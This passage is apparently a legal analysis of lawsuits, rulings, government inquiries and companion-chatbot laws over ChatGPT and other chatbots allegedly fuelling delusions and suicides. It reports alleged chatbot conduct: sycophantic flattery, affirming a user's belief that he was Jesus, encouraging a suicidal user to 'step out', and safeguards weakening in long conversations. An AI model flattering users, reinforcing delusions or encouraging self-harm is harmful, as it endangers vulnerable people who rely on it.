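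| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

In the four fatal cases, the lawyers also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against assisting a suicide. In Shamblin's case, they allege manslaughter as well. These are civil claims, but breaking a criminal law that protects people can count as negligence.

The wording in the last column is the lawyers' and should not be read as diagnoses. The lawyers apply the phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" to every user, including Raine, although his parents' account of his conversations describes no delusion. The firm that now represents the Raines did not write the memorandum.

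### How a long conversation becomes a design defect

In the memorandum, the lawyers blame ChatGPT's design rather than a particular bad reply. They cite its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". They argue that together these features draw a vulnerable user into a long conversation, where ChatGPT's safeguards are least reliable.

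This suits the ordinary-customer test well. Someone who receives a crisis line's number after first mentioning suicide has no reason to expect worse advice three hundred messages later. It also supports a failure-to-warn claim, because a user can't discover the weakness by trying the chatbot for ten minutes. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the Shamblins' allegation that the upgrade to GPT-4o made their son ill and led to his death.

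The best evidence for the argument is OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after Raine died. To win on failure to warn, his parents will need to show that the company knew, or should have known, of this weakness by April. The 377 messages that its software allegedly flagged could help them, since they suggest OpenAI had the information but had not designed the product to act on it.

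California courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The improvements OpenAI reported in October 2025 might therefore help plaintiffs argue that a safer design had been possible.

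Conversation length explains some cases better than others. All eight suits concern GPT-4o, which became riskier as conversations grew longer in tests by Nicholls and colleagues. But ChatGPT began flattering Brooks on the first evening. His lawyers would do better to argue that sycophancy was the defect and that it harmed him over the three weeks that followed.

### The suits of 2026

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. He alleges that in 2025 his conversations with GPT-4o turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks, according to *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In his account, ChatGPT agreed with him that he was Jesus Christ and later claimed that it was also divine. When he said he wanted to end his life, it told him that this was his moment "to step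 out, to detach". He took an overdose and survived because law enforcement found him.

A diagnosis made before the conversations usually helps the defence. Lines's lawyers instead use his diagnosis to support their case against OpenAI, alleging that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his medication and that the company therefore had notice of his illness. A court would have to decide whether telling a chatbot something counts as telling the company. The model could use the information in its context, but OpenAI's employees may never have seen it.

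Lines also seeks an order that would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically. This would limit how long it could encourage self-harm, but it would also abruptly cut off people who have just disclosed suicidal thoughts, which Judd and colleagues consider hazardous.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, as the project now calls itself, announced three more suits with two other firms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a fourth, by James Gates. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allegedly became psychotic over several months of conversation and are recovering. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026 (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

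According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Habib had used ChatGPT for nearly three years to help with homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, the family alleges, ChatGPT led him from the Stoics to Nietzsche and nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death. On 30 March, shortly after two in the morning, he asked it directly about ending his life. Nobody alerted his parents, and he died 23 days later.

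This case will be a harder test of the design argument than the earlier ones. It is normal for a clever fifteen-year-old to want to discuss Nietzsche, and many of the replies may look unobjectionable on their own. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so for most of this period Habib must have been using a newer model, presumably one with the safeguards OpenAI had added since the first suits. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join the existing group of cases about GPT-4o. If Habib's does, his family's lawyers will have to show a defect that persisted after GPT-4o was retired.

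### What the companies answer

#### Misuse and terms of use

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The argument has some merit when a user deliberately disguises a request, for example as research for a story.

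The argument that a user broke the terms of use is weaker against the main allegation. Product law generally expects makers to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users because it knew they would write to the chatbot, and the safeguards are meant for the same users who break the terms by being suicidal.

#### Prior illness and causation

OpenAI also points to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and to the replies in which ChatGPT directed him to sources of help. Google has given a similar response to the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died after two months of conversations with Gemini. In Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, a Google spokesperson says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

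An earlier illness doesn't defeat a claim by itself. In California it is enough that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, and a defendant is generally liable even if a healthier person would have come through unhurt. The plaintiff still has to show that the chatbot made a difference, and population statistics could help with that. If heavy use multiplies the risk of psychosis by R, then the share of cases among heavy users that would not otherwise have occurred is

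(R − 1) ÷ R

This is more than half only when R is above 2, and some American courts have treated a doubled risk as the point at which statistics alone make causation more likely than not. Nobody has measured R for chatbots, so lawyers will depend on the logs and on experts who interpret them, much as Pierre and colleagues did for Ms A. Those experts can disagree, as Brooks's therapist and the psychiatrist who read his transcript do.

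In December a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction to an online platform because New York law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, but a company could raise a similar objection to a claim like Brooks's, in which the harm is mainly psychological.

#### Whether a chatbot is a product

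Strict liability applies to products but not usually to services or ideas. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. The company has made the same argument in Florida suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI also claims a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned.

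The point about factual information carries less weight in the delusion cases, where the plaintiffs complain of encouragement. The point about knowledge could matter in both kinds of case, because the longer and more explicit a conversation is, the harder it is for a company to say it had no means of knowing.

#### Free speech and online immunity

The First Amendment limits the power of the American government, including its courts, to punish speech. The companies can argue that a jury award over a chatbot's words would punish speech and restrict what everyone else may read. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* includes the concern that people could be held liable for a work because a tiny fraction of its audience did something harmful. In the same article, the law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that some speech is unprotected and that some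 states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. The widow of a man killed at Florida State has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what other people post, so a person defamed on a forum normally has to sue whoever wrote the post. This protection is hard to apply to a chatbot's replies because the company's own model generates them. Plaintiffs avoid the issue where they can by suing over memory, human-like design and the pursuit of engagement.

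### What courts have ruled

The most important ruling so far came in a case against a different company, the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She allowed claims including wrongful death and unfair trade practices to proceed, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

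Conway treated the app as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She allowed the company to invoke its users' free speech rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also refused to let the company appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

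Her distinction between defects and ideas is difficult to apply to a delusional spiral. It clearly separates missing age checks, which are part of the app, from a claim that Brooks had discovered a new mathematics, which is an idea. Sycophancy has features of both, because training produces it but it reaches the user only through what the model writes. The alleged weakening of safeguards in longer conversations is easier to classify as a defect, since it concerns how the system behaves regardless of subject. Habib's philosophical conversations look closer to ideas.

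The ruling also did not find the company liable, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. No jury examined the evidence, and no higher court reviewed the ruling, which other judges are free to reject.

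Rulings in the OpenAI cases have mostly been procedural. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve cases be managed together, including those of the Raines, Brooks and the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and the bank acting for the mother's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused arguments over the complaints' legal soundness until a new judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date appears to be public.

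Soelberg's own estate has also sued, in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because it resembled the one over Soelberg's mother's death. Seeborg refused on 13 April, deciding only that both cases could go ahead. In the passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasons that encouraging delusions in a way that leads to suicide is not necessarily the same as encouraging them in a way that leads to killing someone else, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. The logs of 19 harmed users give some support to that distinction, since chatbots discouraged violence much less often than suicide.

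A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared that her former boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

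Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that the families in the Florida State cases had amended their complaints and OpenAI had again asked for dismissal. A decision in those cases could come before one in San Francisco and would probably address whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Inquiries and suits by governments

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The commission wanted to know, among other things, how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. It can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and these orders did not require the companies to adopt any safeguards.

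The attorneys general of 42 states and territories went further in a letter to thirteen AI companies that December. They objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and wanted safety tests before release, outside audits, published timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and notices to users who had been exposed to them. Such a notice would have been useful to Brooks, who got instructions from OpenAI's support staff on how to edit ChatGPT's memory.

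"Outputs" suggests single replies, and a company could satisfy much of the letter by testing one reply at a time. But it would have to review whole conversations to find the users to notify. The letter was not binding, although its signatories can sue.

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida sued it separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida's lawyers allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week so it could launch before Google, and they want a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, and they cite sycophancy as a way to build dependency.

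State lawsuits over misleading safety claims may be easier to prove than private ones, because the state does not usually have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular person's psychosis. It does have to show what OpenAI told the public and why that was misleading. The company's August 2025 statement could help either side, since it is evidence both that OpenAI knew of a weakness and that it disclosed it.

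### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in January 2026. Both set rules for long sessions.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reminder | "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions" | "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions" |
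| Content of the reminder | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| Who must receive it | All users | Users whom the company knows to be minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A procedure for detecting such statements and referring the user to crisis services | A procedure for preventing harmful content, including referral to crisis services |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation |

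Neither law is limited to apps that sell romance or friendship. California's definition requires that a chatbot be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which a general assistant with memory arguably can do. New York's is narrower because it also requires the system to ask unprompted questions about emotions. Both exclude tools such as customer-service bots.

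The timed reminders depend only on elapsed time, so they address neither individual replies nor the conversation as a whole. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, so a reminder every three hours would have interrupted him at most a hundred times, with some 10,000 words from the chatbot between reminders. California's law would not have required the chatbot to advise him to take a break, because he was an adult. New York's reminder that the chatbot is not human would have told him something he already knew, and it does not contradict a user's belief that a machine has become conscious.

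The rules on suicide come closer to regulating what the chatbot writes. But a company can comply with the duty to refer by checking each message for suicidal statements, and neither law requires it to test whether its safeguards still work after several hundred turns. For delusions without any mention of self-harm, neither law requires anything beyond the reminders.

Starting in July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. That count will not show what their chatbots wrote in other replies to the same users.
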